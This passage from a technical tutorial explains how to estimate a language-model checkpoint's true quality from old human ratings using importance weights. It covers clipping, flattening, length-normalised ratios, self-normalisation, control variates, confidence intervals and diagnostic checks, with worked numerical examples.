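Even at a KL of 1 nat, where old labels are still useful, a few large weights can spoil the estimate. With log-normal weights, about one set of 400 labels in ten includes a weight above 50, and that single response then shifts the correction by at least an eighth of its own residual. The usual remedy is clipping, which means choosing a cap $c$ and replacing every larger weight by it:

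$$\hat\theta_c=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N f(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min(W_i,c)\,\big(Y_i-f(x_i,y_i)\big).$$

### What clipping costs and what it saves

Any weight splits into a clipped part and an excess, $W=\min(W,c)+(W-c)_+$, where the excess $(W-c)_+$ is zero for weights below the cap. The full weights give the right correction on average, so the clipped correction is wrong by exactly the part that belongs to the excess:

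$$\text{bias}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(W-c)_+\,(Y-f)\big].$$

If the judge overrates the clipped responses, their residuals are negative and the bias flatters the current checkpoint. When no residual exceeds $R$ in absolute value,

$$|\text{bias}|\le R\,L(c),\qquad L(c)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[(W-c)_+\big].$$

The full weights average 1 and the clipped weights average $1-L(c)$, so $L(c)$ is the lost mass, the share of the current checkpoint's probability that the clipped weights leave out.

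In return, the mean square of the weighted residuals falls by $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(W^2-c^2)_+(Y-f)^2]$. What remains is easy to bound. Since $\min(W,c)^2\le cW$ and $W$ averages 1, the variance of the correction is at most $cR^2/n$, however far apart the checkpoints are. The mean squared error of the correction is then at most

$$R^2\left(L(c)^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\min(W,c)^2]}{n}\right)\le R^2\left(L(c)^2+\frac{c}{n}\right).$$

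Yu and colleagues proved a bound of the same form for capped token weights in training gradients. Their bound is the sum of a squared excess and a second moment that the cap keeps finite. They also found that token ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance in one trained model, which is a good reason to cap only from above.

### Choosing the cap

A common choice is $c=\sqrt n$, which goes back to work by Edward Ionides in 2008. The cap has to grow for the bias to vanish as labels accumulate, but more slowly than $n$ for the variance bound to vanish, and $\sqrt n$ meets both conditions. With this cap, any one label can move the estimate by at most $R/\sqrt n$, which is $0.05R$ with 400 labels. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), Ionides proved that the truncated weights have finite variance and that the estimate converges to the truth under weak conditions.

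Capping at $\sqrt n$ also makes the bias shrink at least as fast as the standard error. Because $(W-c)_+\le W^2/(4c)$ for every weight, the lost mass is at most $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W^2]/(4\sqrt n)$. With log-normal weights and 400 labels, this bound is 0.09 at a KL of 1 nat. At 5 nats it is 275, which is uninformative because the lost mass cannot exceed 1.

Other rules adapt the cap to the data. *New Bounds and Truncation Boundaries for Importance Sampling* (2025) derives a cap from the sample size, the divergence between the two distributions and the desired confidence level $1-\delta$. With the second moment as the measure of divergence, and leaving out a constant, the cap is

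$$c\propto\sqrt{\frac{n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W^2]}{\ln(2/\delta)}}.$$

For 400 labels and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 28 at a KL of 1 nat and about 1,500 at 5 nats. At 5 nats, only about 2% of 400-label samples contain a weight above 1,500, so the cap would almost never change anything.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights and replaces them with the values the fit predicts. This avoids choosing a fixed cap, but the analyst still has to decide where the tail begins, which the paper calls non-trivial in finite samples. Like the ESS, the fit uses only the weights in the sample, so it can't detect missing responses.

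The current checkpoint's fresh responses offer a more direct way. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) proves that the density of the weights under the target distribution equals $w$ times their density under the sampling distribution. It follows that

$$L(c)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\left(1-\frac cW\right)_+\right],\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[\min(W,c)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\min(W,c)^2}{W}\right].$$

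A team can estimate both from the responses it generated for the proxy average, without any human ratings. Each term in the first average lies between 0 and 1, so with 10,000 fresh responses the standard error of the lost mass is at most 0.005. The team can then pick the cap that minimizes the error bound. With 400 labels and log-normal weights, the best cap at a KL of 1 nat is close to 20, so the square-root rule is about right in this case. At 5 nats the best cap is around 150, but the bound on the root-mean-square error is still about $0.48R$, so no cap makes 400 labels sufficient at that distance.

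### A cap of 20 with 400 labels

For log-normal weights the lost mass has a closed form. With $s^2=2\,\text{KL}$ and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$L(c)=\Phi\left(\frac{s^2/2-\ln c}{s}\right)-c\,\Phi\left(\frac{-s^2/2-\ln c}{s}\right).$$

At a KL of 1 nat and a cap of 20, this is $0.079-0.047=0.032$. At 5 nats it is $0.737-0.115=0.622$.

The example with plain, padded and wrong answers illustrates how this affects an estimate. Its proxy average is 0.71, its true quality is 0.52 and its mean squared residual is 0.28. Assuming also that the mean residual is −0.19 for responses of every weight isolates the effect of the lost mass.

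| KL (nats) | Current responses above the cap | Lost mass | Standard error, no cap | Standard error, cap of 20 | Average estimate with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 3% | 0.071 | 0.056 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 31% | 18% | 0.19 | 0.065 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 74% | 62% | 3.9 | 0.052 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 94% | 90% | 580 | 0.028 | 0.69 |

The cap works well at 1 nat, where it lowers the standard error by about a fifth and adds a bias of only 0.006. At 5 nats it reduces a very large standard error to a reasonable one, but keeps only 38% of the correction. At 10 nats the estimate has the smallest standard error in the table but is the furthest from the truth.

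### Why the estimate returns to the proxy

As the checkpoints move apart, the average clipped weight approaches zero and the estimate approaches the proxy average, which the human ratings were supposed to check. Even without a cap, collapsed weights pull the estimate toward the proxy average in nearly every sample, but rare, enormous corrections offset this shrinkage on average. Clipping removes those corrections, so the estimate becomes biased toward the proxy average.

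In the table, ordinary PPI would have given 0.52 in every row, because the residual there doesn't depend on the weight. All of the bias comes from the weights averaging less than 1. Dividing by the sum of the weights removes bias from this source.

The rest of the bias depends on which responses lose weight. Clipping reduces the weight of responses that training has made much more likely. If they became more likely because of a fault in the judge, their residuals are more negative than average. In the example with three kinds of answer, the padded answers have weight 2. A cap of 1.5 removes 15% of the mass, all of it from padded answers with a mean residual of −0.3, so the bias is $0.15\times0.3=0.045$. Removing the same mass evenly from all answers would give a bias of 0.029.

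Long responses are also more likely to have weights above a fixed cap. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the log sequence ratios of 217,454 responses from a training run were close to normal, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 times the square root of the length. If weights with that spread are log-normal, capping them at 20 removes 0.1% of the total weight of 1,000-token responses and 58% of the total weight of 10,000-token responses. The clipped correction then mostly reflects the judge's errors on short responses.

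Mao and colleagues let the cap grow with length, from about 2.6 at 1,000 tokens to 20 at 10,000, so that training clips about the same fraction of short and long responses. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the final average over three maths benchmarks to 49.0%, compared with 46.1% for a fixed cap. But clipping old responses at equal rates does not equalise the mass lost under the current checkpoint. Under the same log-normal assumption, the lost mass is still 58% at 10,000 tokens and rises from 0.1% to 12% at 1,000 tokens, so the rule makes estimates of a mean worse for short responses without improving them for long ones.

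### What other weights estimate

Clipping is one of several ways to tame the weights. Shen and colleagues give a formula that allows a direct comparison. If $\phi$ is the modified weight and $r$ the residual, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\phi\,r]=Z\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r],\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\phi],\qquad Q\propto\pi_0\,\phi.$$

Every modified weight therefore gives the exact mean residual for some policy $Q$, multiplied by the average weight $Z$. The correction is right if $Q$ is the current checkpoint and $Z$ is 1.

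| Method | Weight | Policy $Q$ that it describes | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | $\min(W,c)$ | $\propto\min(\pi,\,c\,\pi_0)$ | $c$ |
| Rejection | $W$ if $W\le c$, otherwise 0 | $\pi$ without the responses where $W>c$ | $c$ |
| Capping each token ratio $\rho_t$ | $\prod_t\min(\rho_t,c)$ | $\propto\pi_0\prod_t\min(\rho_t,c)$ | $c^T$ |
| Flattening | $W^\eta$ | $\propto\pi_0^{1-\eta}\,\pi^{\eta}$ | no limit |
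| Relative weights | $W/(\alpha+(1-\alpha)W)$ | $\propto\pi\,\pi_0/(\alpha\pi_0+(1-\alpha)\pi)$ | $1/(1-\alpha)$ |
| Length-normalised ratio | $W^{1/T}$ | $\propto\pi_0^{1-1/T}\,\pi^{1/T}$ at length $T$ | no limit |

Rejection drops responses whose ratios exceed a cutoff. It therefore estimates how good the current checkpoint is on responses that the earlier one was also fairly likely to write, rather than on all its responses. With log-normal weights and a cutoff of 20, those make up 92% of the current checkpoint's responses at a KL divergence of 1 nat and 26% at 5 nats. Clipping at 20 keeps more of the current checkpoint's probability mass, 97% and 38%, because responses with larger ratios still count with a weight of 20.

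Rejection can work well in training. Shen and colleagues use a smooth version, which weights responses with above-average reward by $W^2e^{3(1-W)}$. A response that is five times as likely under the current policy as under the policy that generated it gets a weight of 0.00015. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the method averaged 70.0% on four maths benchmarks, against 59.1% for the best of the three main alternatives. The same weights would be a poor choice for evaluation, because responses that reflect what the model has recently learned to do would count for almost nothing.

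Capping each token's ratio can leave the weights with high variance and also add a large bias, although it looks milder than capping the whole product. The variance can stay high because the cap hardly limits the sequence weight. For example, 1,000 tokens with a ratio of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, and no reasonable cap would change any of those ratios. The bias grows because the small reductions from capping also multiply. Suppose training moves two tokens' probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2. The rarer token then has a ratio of 2, and a cap of 1.5 lowers the average token weight from 1 to 0.95. After 100 such choices, the average sequence weight is about 0.006 instead of 1.

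Token caps make more sense for training than for estimating a mean rating. Each token's gradient can have its own weight in training, whereas a mean rating has no separate term for each token because people rate the whole response. For training, Yu and colleagues get better results with a cap that is tighter for tokens to which the model gives high probability. On one model, the gradient bias was 0.0064 with this cap, compared with 0.0078 with a fixed cap of 2.

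**Flattening.** Raising every weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1 moves the estimate gradually from ordinary PPI, at $\eta=0$, to full weighting at $\eta=1$. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, trace the idea to work by Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. For log-normal weights, the average weight and the surviving share of labels are

$$Z=e^{-\eta(1-\eta)\text{KL}},\qquad\frac{\text{ESS}}{n}\approx e^{-2\eta^2\text{KL}}.$$

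At a KL of 5 nats, flattening the weights with $\eta=0.5$ raises the effective sample size from 0.005% to 8% of the actual sample size. However, the correction then applies to a policy halfway between the checkpoints, and it is also 71% too small because the flattened weights have a mean $Z$ of 0.29 instead of 1.

How much bias flattening adds apart from this scale error depends on the residuals. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, study the exponent in weighted regression. In large samples, an exponent below 1 can change the coefficients only if the regression model is wrong. A mean is a regression with only a constant, and that model is correct when every response has the same expected residual. In that case ordinary PPI is already unbiased, so flattening is sure to add no such bias only when the weights aren't needed to remove bias.

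The paper lists an information criterion and importance-weighted cross-validation as standard ways to choose the exponent, and proposes averaging over several exponents instead. These methods are designed for prediction. Cross-validation with the full weights would also bring back the large weights that flattening is meant to avoid.

**Relative weights** put a mixture of the two policies in the denominator, which gives a soft cap. With $\alpha=0.9$, a ratio of 2 becomes 1.8, a ratio of 20 becomes 6.9, and no weight exceeds 10. Kimura and Hino describe these weights as computationally more stable than flattened ones. The weights are exact only if the labelled responses came from that mixture, as they can when a team pools labels from several checkpoints. Here all the labelled responses come from $\pi_0$, so the estimate is biased.

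### The length-normalised ratio

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a training algorithm from Alibaba's Qwen team, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)=W^{1/T}.$$

This is flattening with $\eta=1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the response. The team says it does this to reduce variance and to put responses of all lengths on the same numerical scale, so that one clipping range suits them all. The team also reports that mixture-of-experts models trained stably without routing replay, which its earlier algorithm had needed.

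The exponent is far too small for estimating a mean. If the current checkpoint's log ratio is 10 nats on a 10,000-token response, the full weight is about 22,000 and the length-normalised weight is 1.001. With all the weights close to 1, the estimate is nearly the same as ordinary PPI and keeps almost all of its bias. The effective sample size would be nearly 400 out of 400, but this only shows that the weights are almost equal.

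The exponent also varies with response length. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that two responses with the same average log ratio per token get the same weight whatever their lengths. If that average is 0.01 nats, the true ratio is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 22,000 for 1,000 tokens, yet both responses get a weight of 1.01. The correction is therefore weaker for long responses, where the policies have more tokens over which to diverge.

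Training can tolerate this because an update only has to improve the policy, whereas an evaluation has to produce the right number. The weights may contribute little to GSPO's performance. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared GSPO with and without the length-normalised weights, training Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths problems. Both versions kept the clipping rule, which drops responses whose ratio has moved too far. The learning curves mostly overlapped, as expected if nearly all the weights are close to 1.

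### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) also apply flattened weights to old preference labels, for a purpose close to evaluation. A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on. To get a proxy that is accurate for the current checkpoint, they retrain the reward model on the same old labels, weighting each pair of responses by the product of its two sequence ratios.

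The study used a large reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, in place of human raters. A starting model generated about 278,000 pairs of responses, and the large model chose the better one in each pair. A smaller reward model learned from these choices and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Between rounds of 100,000 training samples, the study computed new weights and retrained the small reward model on the original pairs before continuing to train the policy.

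They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on a chatbot dataset with short answers. The table gives the share of responses that the large reward model preferred to a reference answer.

| Model and task | Standard reinforcement learning | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
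| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points. The other rows come from single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the large reward model as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 62.9% after two rounds and 70.4% after three. The full procedure clearly beats standard training on summaries, but its gains on the chatbot task are small.

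It is much less clear that the importance weights produced the improvement. All the language-model experiments used relative weights with $\alpha=0.9$ and then raised them to the power $\eta=0.001$. Flattening alone turns a log ratio of 30 nats, a ratio of about ten trillion, into a weight of $e^{0.03}=1.03$. Relative weights can't exceed 10, so with both steps the final weight is at most $10^{0.001}=1.002$. A log ratio of −30 nats gives a weight of 0.97. The reward model was therefore retrained on almost equally weighted data.

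(The paper suggests that $\eta=0.001$ roughly matches the geometric mean of the token ratios for its 106-token answers. That would be an exponent of $1/106$, or about 0.009.)

The paper's theory does not cover such weights either. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, as the number of labels grows, full importance weighting leads to the best available reward model for the current policy. They did use full weights in a two-dimensional toy problem, where the method came close to the optimal policy in three rounds while standard training stalled.

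An ablation on Pythia 1B points to a different cause. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the starting model. The new method also moves this reference to the latest policy at the start of each round. In single runs on summaries, the win rates were:

- 59.6% for standard training
- 60.0% when only the value network and the optimiser were reset
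- 67.5% when only the reference policy changed, with the original reward model
- 68.6% for the full method with two rounds
- 71.7% for the full method with three rounds

Changing the reference alone accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained in two rounds. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs. Three rounds add 4.2 points over the changed reference, which is more suggestive, but two single runs could easily differ by 3 or 4 points by chance. Weakening the penalty throughout standard training also helped, but less than the full method did.

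Varying the exponent $\eta$ shows no clear effect of the weights. With flattening alone and two rounds, the win rates were 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2% for $\eta$ of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, against 64.4% for standard training. At $\eta=0.03$, a 30-nat log ratio becomes a weight of 2.5, which is no longer negligible reweighting, but the result is no better than at $\eta=0.001$, where the weights are almost equal. There is no comparison run that retrains the reward model with exactly equal weights, so the gain from three rounds could come from the retraining itself.

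For evaluation, these settings would leave the bias in place. In the example with padded answers, $\eta=0.001$ reduces their weight from 2 to 1.0007, and the estimate is 0.61, the same as without weights.

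## Dividing by the sum of the weights, and confidence intervals

Self-normalisation makes up for weights that average less than 1 by dividing the weighted residuals by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of labels. With $r_i=Y_i-f(x_i,y_i)$ for the residual, the correction is

$$\hat C_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i W_i\,r_i}{\sum_i W_i},$$

and adding it to the proxy average gives the estimate. Survey statisticians know this form as the Hájek estimator, and Datta and Polson point out that ordinary PPI is the special case with equal weights.

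Since no weight is negative, the correction is a weighted average of the observed residuals and can't fall outside their range. A single enormous weight can no longer produce a correction of −19. (The final estimate can still land slightly outside the 0-to-1 scale, because the proxy average comes from different responses.)

### A proxy that is wrong by a constant

Suppose the judge scores every response 0.2 too high, so that every residual is −0.2. The self-normalised correction is then

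$$\frac{\sum_i W_i\times(-0.2)}{\sum_i W_i}=-0.2,$$

whatever the weights are. Without the division, the correction is −0.2 times the average weight. If the average weight in the sample is only 0.2, as can easily happen with long responses, the correction is −0.04 and the estimate is 0.16 too high.

More generally, adding a constant to every proxy score raises the proxy average and lowers the correction by the same amount, so the estimate stays the same. *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits* (2024) notes a similar result for training: adding a constant to all rewards leaves the self-normalised gradient unchanged. Real residuals vary, but the method recovers their common part exactly, and the weights affect only the part that varies.

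The division also helps when the weights are capped. In the example with padded answers, a cap of 1.5 gave an estimate of 0.565 instead of 0.52. Dividing by the sum of the capped weights lowers the estimate to 0.539. Some error remains because the cap also changed the mix of answers.

When a sample lacks some of the responses that the current checkpoint writes, the plain correction in effect gives the missing ones a residual of zero, while the self-normalised correction gives them the average residual of the responses that are present. The average is usually a better guess, but it still overestimates the model's performance if training has favoured responses that the judge overrates. Self-normalising also requires the old distribution to cover the whole new one, including responses that contribute nothing to the numerator. Owen (2025) points out in *Zero variance self-normalized importance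 sampling via estimating equations* that the denominator does not converge to 1 without this coverage.

### Bias and variance of the ratio

Dividing one random average by another introduces a small bias. Let $C$ be the true mean residual under $\pi$, $\bar W$ the average weight in the sample, and $L=\frac1n\sum_i W_i(r_i-C)$, which has mean zero. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, use an exact identity that in this notation reads

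$$\hat C_{\text{SN}}-C=\frac{L}{\bar W}=L-L\,\frac{\bar W-1}{\bar W}.$$

The first term averages zero. In a large sample the denominator of the second is close to 1, so the bias is about $-\mathbb{E}[L(\bar W-1)]$. Both factors are averages over the same $n$ labels, and products of terms from different labels average zero. Only the $n$ products of a label with itself remain, out of $n^2$, which leaves

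$$\text{bias}\approx-\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[W^2(r-C)\big].$$

*Simulating general noise nearly as cheaply as Pauli noise* (2025) derives the same formula with a Taylor expansion. In the example with three kinds of answer, the expectation is −0.0945, so with 400 labels the bias is about 0.0002, which is negligible.

The variance comes from $L$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat C_{\text{SN}})\approx\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[W^2(r-C)^2\big].$$

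In the example, this lowers the standard error of the estimate from 0.032 to 0.030. If every residual is within $\delta$ of $C$, the variance of the correction is at most $\delta^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W^2]/n$, as *Large Language Bayes* (2025) shows, so its standard error is at most $\delta$ divided by the square root of the true ESS.

The variance of the self-normalised estimator also cannot fall below $(\mathbb{E}_\pi|r-C|)^2/n$, which it reaches when responses are drawn in proportion to $\pi\,|r-C|$. By contrast, plain importance sampling of a non-negative quantity could in principle have zero variance, given an ideal source of samples. With 400 labels in the example, the self-normalised estimator's standard error is at least 0.023, whichever policy wrote the responses. Rating the current checkpoint's own responses would give 0.025.

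### When one label holds most of the weight

These formulas assume that $\bar W$ is close to 1. The statistician Patrick Rebeschini points out in lecture slides that after a collapse, one or two labels hold most of the total weight, so the self-normalised correction is roughly their residual. If the heaviest label in the example belongs to a padded answer with a proxy score of 0.8, one rater's verdict on that answer determines the estimated quality. If the rater accepted it, the residual is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.91. If not, the residual is −0.8 and the estimate is −0.09.

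The plain correction would have been close to zero in most such samples, leaving the estimate near the proxy average of 0.71. Self-normalisation replaces this predictable bias with an error that is unpredictable because it depends on which label dominates. It is still the better choice if the residuals hardly vary, because the dominant label then makes little difference.

The weights can collapse even when each is a product of only ten ratios, rather than one ratio for each of thousands of tokens. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, estimates the chance that a software project with ten tasks takes more than 70 days. He first draws task times that are four times as long on average, then reweights them. With 10,000 draws, the ESS was 4.9, and one draw had 43% of the weight.

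### The average weight as a control variate

The weights should average 1, and there is another way to use this fact. Subtracting a multiple $\beta$ of the discrepancy gives

$$\hat C_\beta=\frac1n\sum_i W_i r_i-\beta\,(\bar W-1).$$

The last term has mean zero, so any fixed $\beta$ leaves the correction unbiased. Statisticians call a quantity with a known mean, used in this way, a control variate. In large samples, self-normalising is equivalent to setting $\beta=C$. But the variance is lowest at

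$$\beta^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}(W,Wr)}{\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_0}(W)},$$

and Jeunen and Gupta show that the saving over self-normalisation is $\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_0}(W)\,(C-\beta^*)^2/n$.

In the example, $C$ is −0.19 and $\beta^*$ is −0.4. Swapping a plain answer for a padded one adds 1.5 to the sum of the weights and −0.6 to the sum of the weighted residuals, and the ratio of the two is −0.4. Suppose that a sample of 400 labels contains 250 plain, 110 padded and 40 wrong answers instead of the expected 240, 120 and 40, and that raters accept each kind at its usual rate. The average weight is 0.9625. With a proxy average of 0.71, the results are:

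| Method | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | −0.175 | 0.535 |
| Self-normalised | −0.182 | 0.528 |
| Control variate, $\beta$ from the sample | −0.190 | 0.520 |

The control variate recovers the true quality because this sample's only flaw is that it has too few padded answers. Over repeated samples, most of the noise comes from individual raters' verdicts, so the standard error falls only from 0.030 to 0.029.

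Owen does the whole calculation with a regression whose predictors are density ratios minus 1. Here, that means regressing $W_ir_i$ on $W_i-1$ and taking the intercept as the correction. If every residual is the same constant, the line fits perfectly and the intercept is that constant, which is also the main advantage of self-normalisation. But the method has the same main weakness too. When one weight is much larger than the others, the line passes almost exactly through that label's data point, and the intercept is again close to that label's residual.

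Estimating $\beta$ from the same labels brings back a bias of order $1/n$, which cross-fitting removes. Jeunen and Gupta recommend the control variate once there is a modest amount of data and regard self-normalisation as a convenient default for very small samples. They expect little practical difference between the two methods when the policies are close.

### Building the confidence interval

As before, the variances of the proxy average and the correction add, so the 95% interval for the self-normalised estimate is

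$$\hat\theta_{\text{SN}}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_f^2}{N}+\frac{\sum_i W_i^2\,(r_i-\hat C_{\text{SN}})^2}{\left(\sum_i W_i\right)^2}},$$

where $s_f^2$ is the sample variance of the proxy scores on fresh responses. For plain weighting, the second term is the sample variance of $W_ir_i$ divided by $n$.

In the sample with too few padded answers, the weights add up to 385 and the sum in the numerator is 135.2, so the second term is $135.2/385^2=0.00091$. With 10,000 fresh responses, the first term is 0.000003, so the standard error is 0.030 and the interval runs from 0.47 to 0.59.

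Capping the weights biases the estimate, so the interval needs to be wider. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier that depends on the ratio of the largest possible bias to the standard error. In the earlier case of log-normal weights with a KL of 1 nat, a cap of 20 and no self-normalisation, the lost mass is 0.032 and no residual exceeds 0.8 in absolute value, so the bias is at most 0.026. The standard error is 0.056, which gives a multiplier of 2.15 and widens the interval from ±0.110 to ±0.120.

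### Why the interval can be far too narrow

Like the ESS, the estimated variance doesn't account for anything missing from the sample, so the interval can be too narrow in the same cases where its centre is wrong. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* illustrates this with weights of infinite variance. The sample variance of such weights is always finite, but it keeps growing as the sample grows.

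Importance weights for language models have finite variance if outputs have a length limit and no token has zero probability under $\pi_0$. The ratio is then bounded, so the central limit theorem, which justifies the 1.96, applies once the sample is large enough. But according to the published version of *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, the bound can be so large in high dimensions that the estimate behaves as if the variance were infinite. The sample needed for the theorem to apply may be far larger than any rating budget allows.

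Self-normalisation can make the interval narrower as the estimate gets worse. Its variance formula uses each residual's distance from $\hat C_{\text{SN}}$. If one label has nearly all the weight, $\hat C_{\text{SN}}$ nearly equals that label's residual, so the distance is close to zero. Suppose a label with residual −0.8 has 99% of the weight and the remaining residuals average −0.1. The correction is −0.793 and the standard error is about 0.007, so the interval extends only 0.014 to either side of an estimate that depends almost entirely on one rating.

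Bootstrapping means drawing many new samples from the existing labels, with replacement, and seeing how much the estimate varies. About 63% of these samples would contain the dominant label and give a correction near −0.8, while the others would give very different values. The bootstrap would therefore reveal this problem, but the label's 99% share already does.

The bootstrap can't reveal missing responses, because it only redraws labels already in the sample. In the earlier case, where half of the current checkpoint's probability is on one response that the old checkpoint almost never writes, every weight in a typical sample is about 0.5. Every bootstrap sample then has the same equal weights, so the interval is as narrow as that of ordinary PPI.

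### Checks to run before trusting the interval

The average weight comes first, and it must be calculated from the raw weights because normalised weights always average 1. In the sample of 400, the average is 0.9625, about one standard error below 1, which is within ordinary sampling variation. An average far below 1 suggests missing responses, and an average well above 1 suggests training on the rated responses or a wrong temperature.

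The largest weight in this sample is 0.5% of the total, below the 1% threshold that Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest. With 400 labels, that threshold limits each label to four times the average weight.

The ESS adds information about the rest of the weights. It should also be computed from the raw weights, because capping or flattening them inflates it. A version in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* accounts for the outcomes by dividing the unweighted variance of the residuals by the estimated variance of the weighted mean. For 400 labels in the example, this version gives 252, compared with 276 for the ordinary ESS, but it needs ratings.

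**Tail index.** The Pareto fit that smooths the weights also gives the paper's main diagnostic, a shape $k$ that describes how quickly large weights become rare. With 400 labels, the fit uses the 60 largest weights. If $k$ is positive, only moments of order below $1/k$ are finite, so the variance is infinite when $k \ge 0.5$. The simpler Hill estimator of $k$ averages $\log(W_i/u)$ over the weights above a threshold $u$.

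Pareto smoothing can cope with somewhat heavier tails than plain weighting. The paper recommends a warning when the estimated $k$ exceeds

$$\min\left(1-\frac{1}{\log_{10}n},\;0.7\right),$$

which is 0.62 for 400 labels. At $k=0.7$, the error of the unsmoothed average weight shrinks in proportion to $n^{-0.3}$, so halving it takes ten times as many labels instead of four. An estimated $k$ can also be high when the true variance is finite but enormous, which is what makes it useful for language models. The paper suggests fitting $k$ to the products $W_ir_i$ as well, in both tails, and using the larger value.

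The most informative check is to re-estimate a quantity that the fresh responses already reveal. For any function $h$ of a response, such as its length or proxy score, correct weights satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[W\,h]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[h],$$

one of the identities that *Causal Judge Evaluation* uses to calibrate weights. Setting $h=1$ gives the check on the average weight. In the sample of 400, the old responses have an unweighted mean proxy score of 0.678. Self-normalised weighting raises it to 0.705, with a standard error of 0.010, and the fresh responses average 0.71. The weights have therefore done their job for the proxy score.

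This check can detect the missing response that the bootstrap overlooks. If that response scores 0.9 and all others average 0.7, the estimate from the old data is 0.7, while the fresh responses average 0.8. The check would fail only if the missing response looked average on everything the team compared. It is therefore best to compare quantities related to the judge's likely faults, such as length if the judge may favour padding. If the lengths agree, the team can worry less about padding but has learned little about flattery.

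### Using the same labels at every checkpoint

When a team applies one set of labels to a whole training run, the errors at different checkpoints are related. Suppose raters happened to accept 55% of the padded answers in the sample instead of the usual 50%, a difference of about one standard error with 120 such answers. With the correct weights, the resulting error is 0.05 times the share of padded answers, or 0.015 at the earlier checkpoint, where the share is 0.3, and 0.030 at the current one, where it is 0.6. The error grows smoothly as training continues, so it looks like a trend.

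Over short distances, however, the shared labels are a great help. The difference between two checkpoints' corrections is

$$\frac1n\sum_i(W_i'-W_i)\,r_i,$$

where $W'$ is the ratio for the later checkpoint. A label with the same weight at both contributes nothing. *Δ-OPE* (2024) develops estimators of such differences in plain, self-normalised and control-variate form.

Suppose the next checkpoint turns another 5% of all answers from plain to padded, so that true quality falls from 0.52 to 0.51. Each estimate has a standard error above 0.03, and their intervals overlap almost completely. If the errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 0.047. With shared labels and 10,000 fresh responses from each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is 0.004, so the expected drop of 0.01 is about two and a half standard errors. An interval for the difference is therefore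 better for comparing neighbouring checkpoints than two separate intervals.

Repeated testing is a separate problem. If a team computes a 95% interval at each of 20 checkpoints and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is 64%. When the checkpoints share labels, the chance is typically lower, but the misses tend to occur at consecutive checkpoints. The simplest protection is to divide the 5% error rate among the checkpoints, which works however the errors are correlated. For 20 checkpoints, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 3.02 and makes the intervals about 50% wider.

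If nobody knows in advance how many checkpoints there will be, *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* offers a schedule that never runs out. At the $t$-th look, the permitted error rate is

$$\alpha_t=\frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2t^2},$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not the policy. These rates add up to $\alpha$ over infinitely many looks, and the quantity of interest may be different each time. The multiplier is about 2.2 at the first checkpoint and 4.0 at the twentieth. Both methods assume that each interval would be valid by itself, so neither repairs an interval whose weights have collapsed.

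### What anytime-valid intervals add

A related problem arises when a team keeps collecting ratings. If an interval is inconclusive, it is tempting to rate more responses and look again. The final number of labels then depends on the results, which invalidates an ordinary confidence interval. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $[L_t,U_t]$ that satisfies

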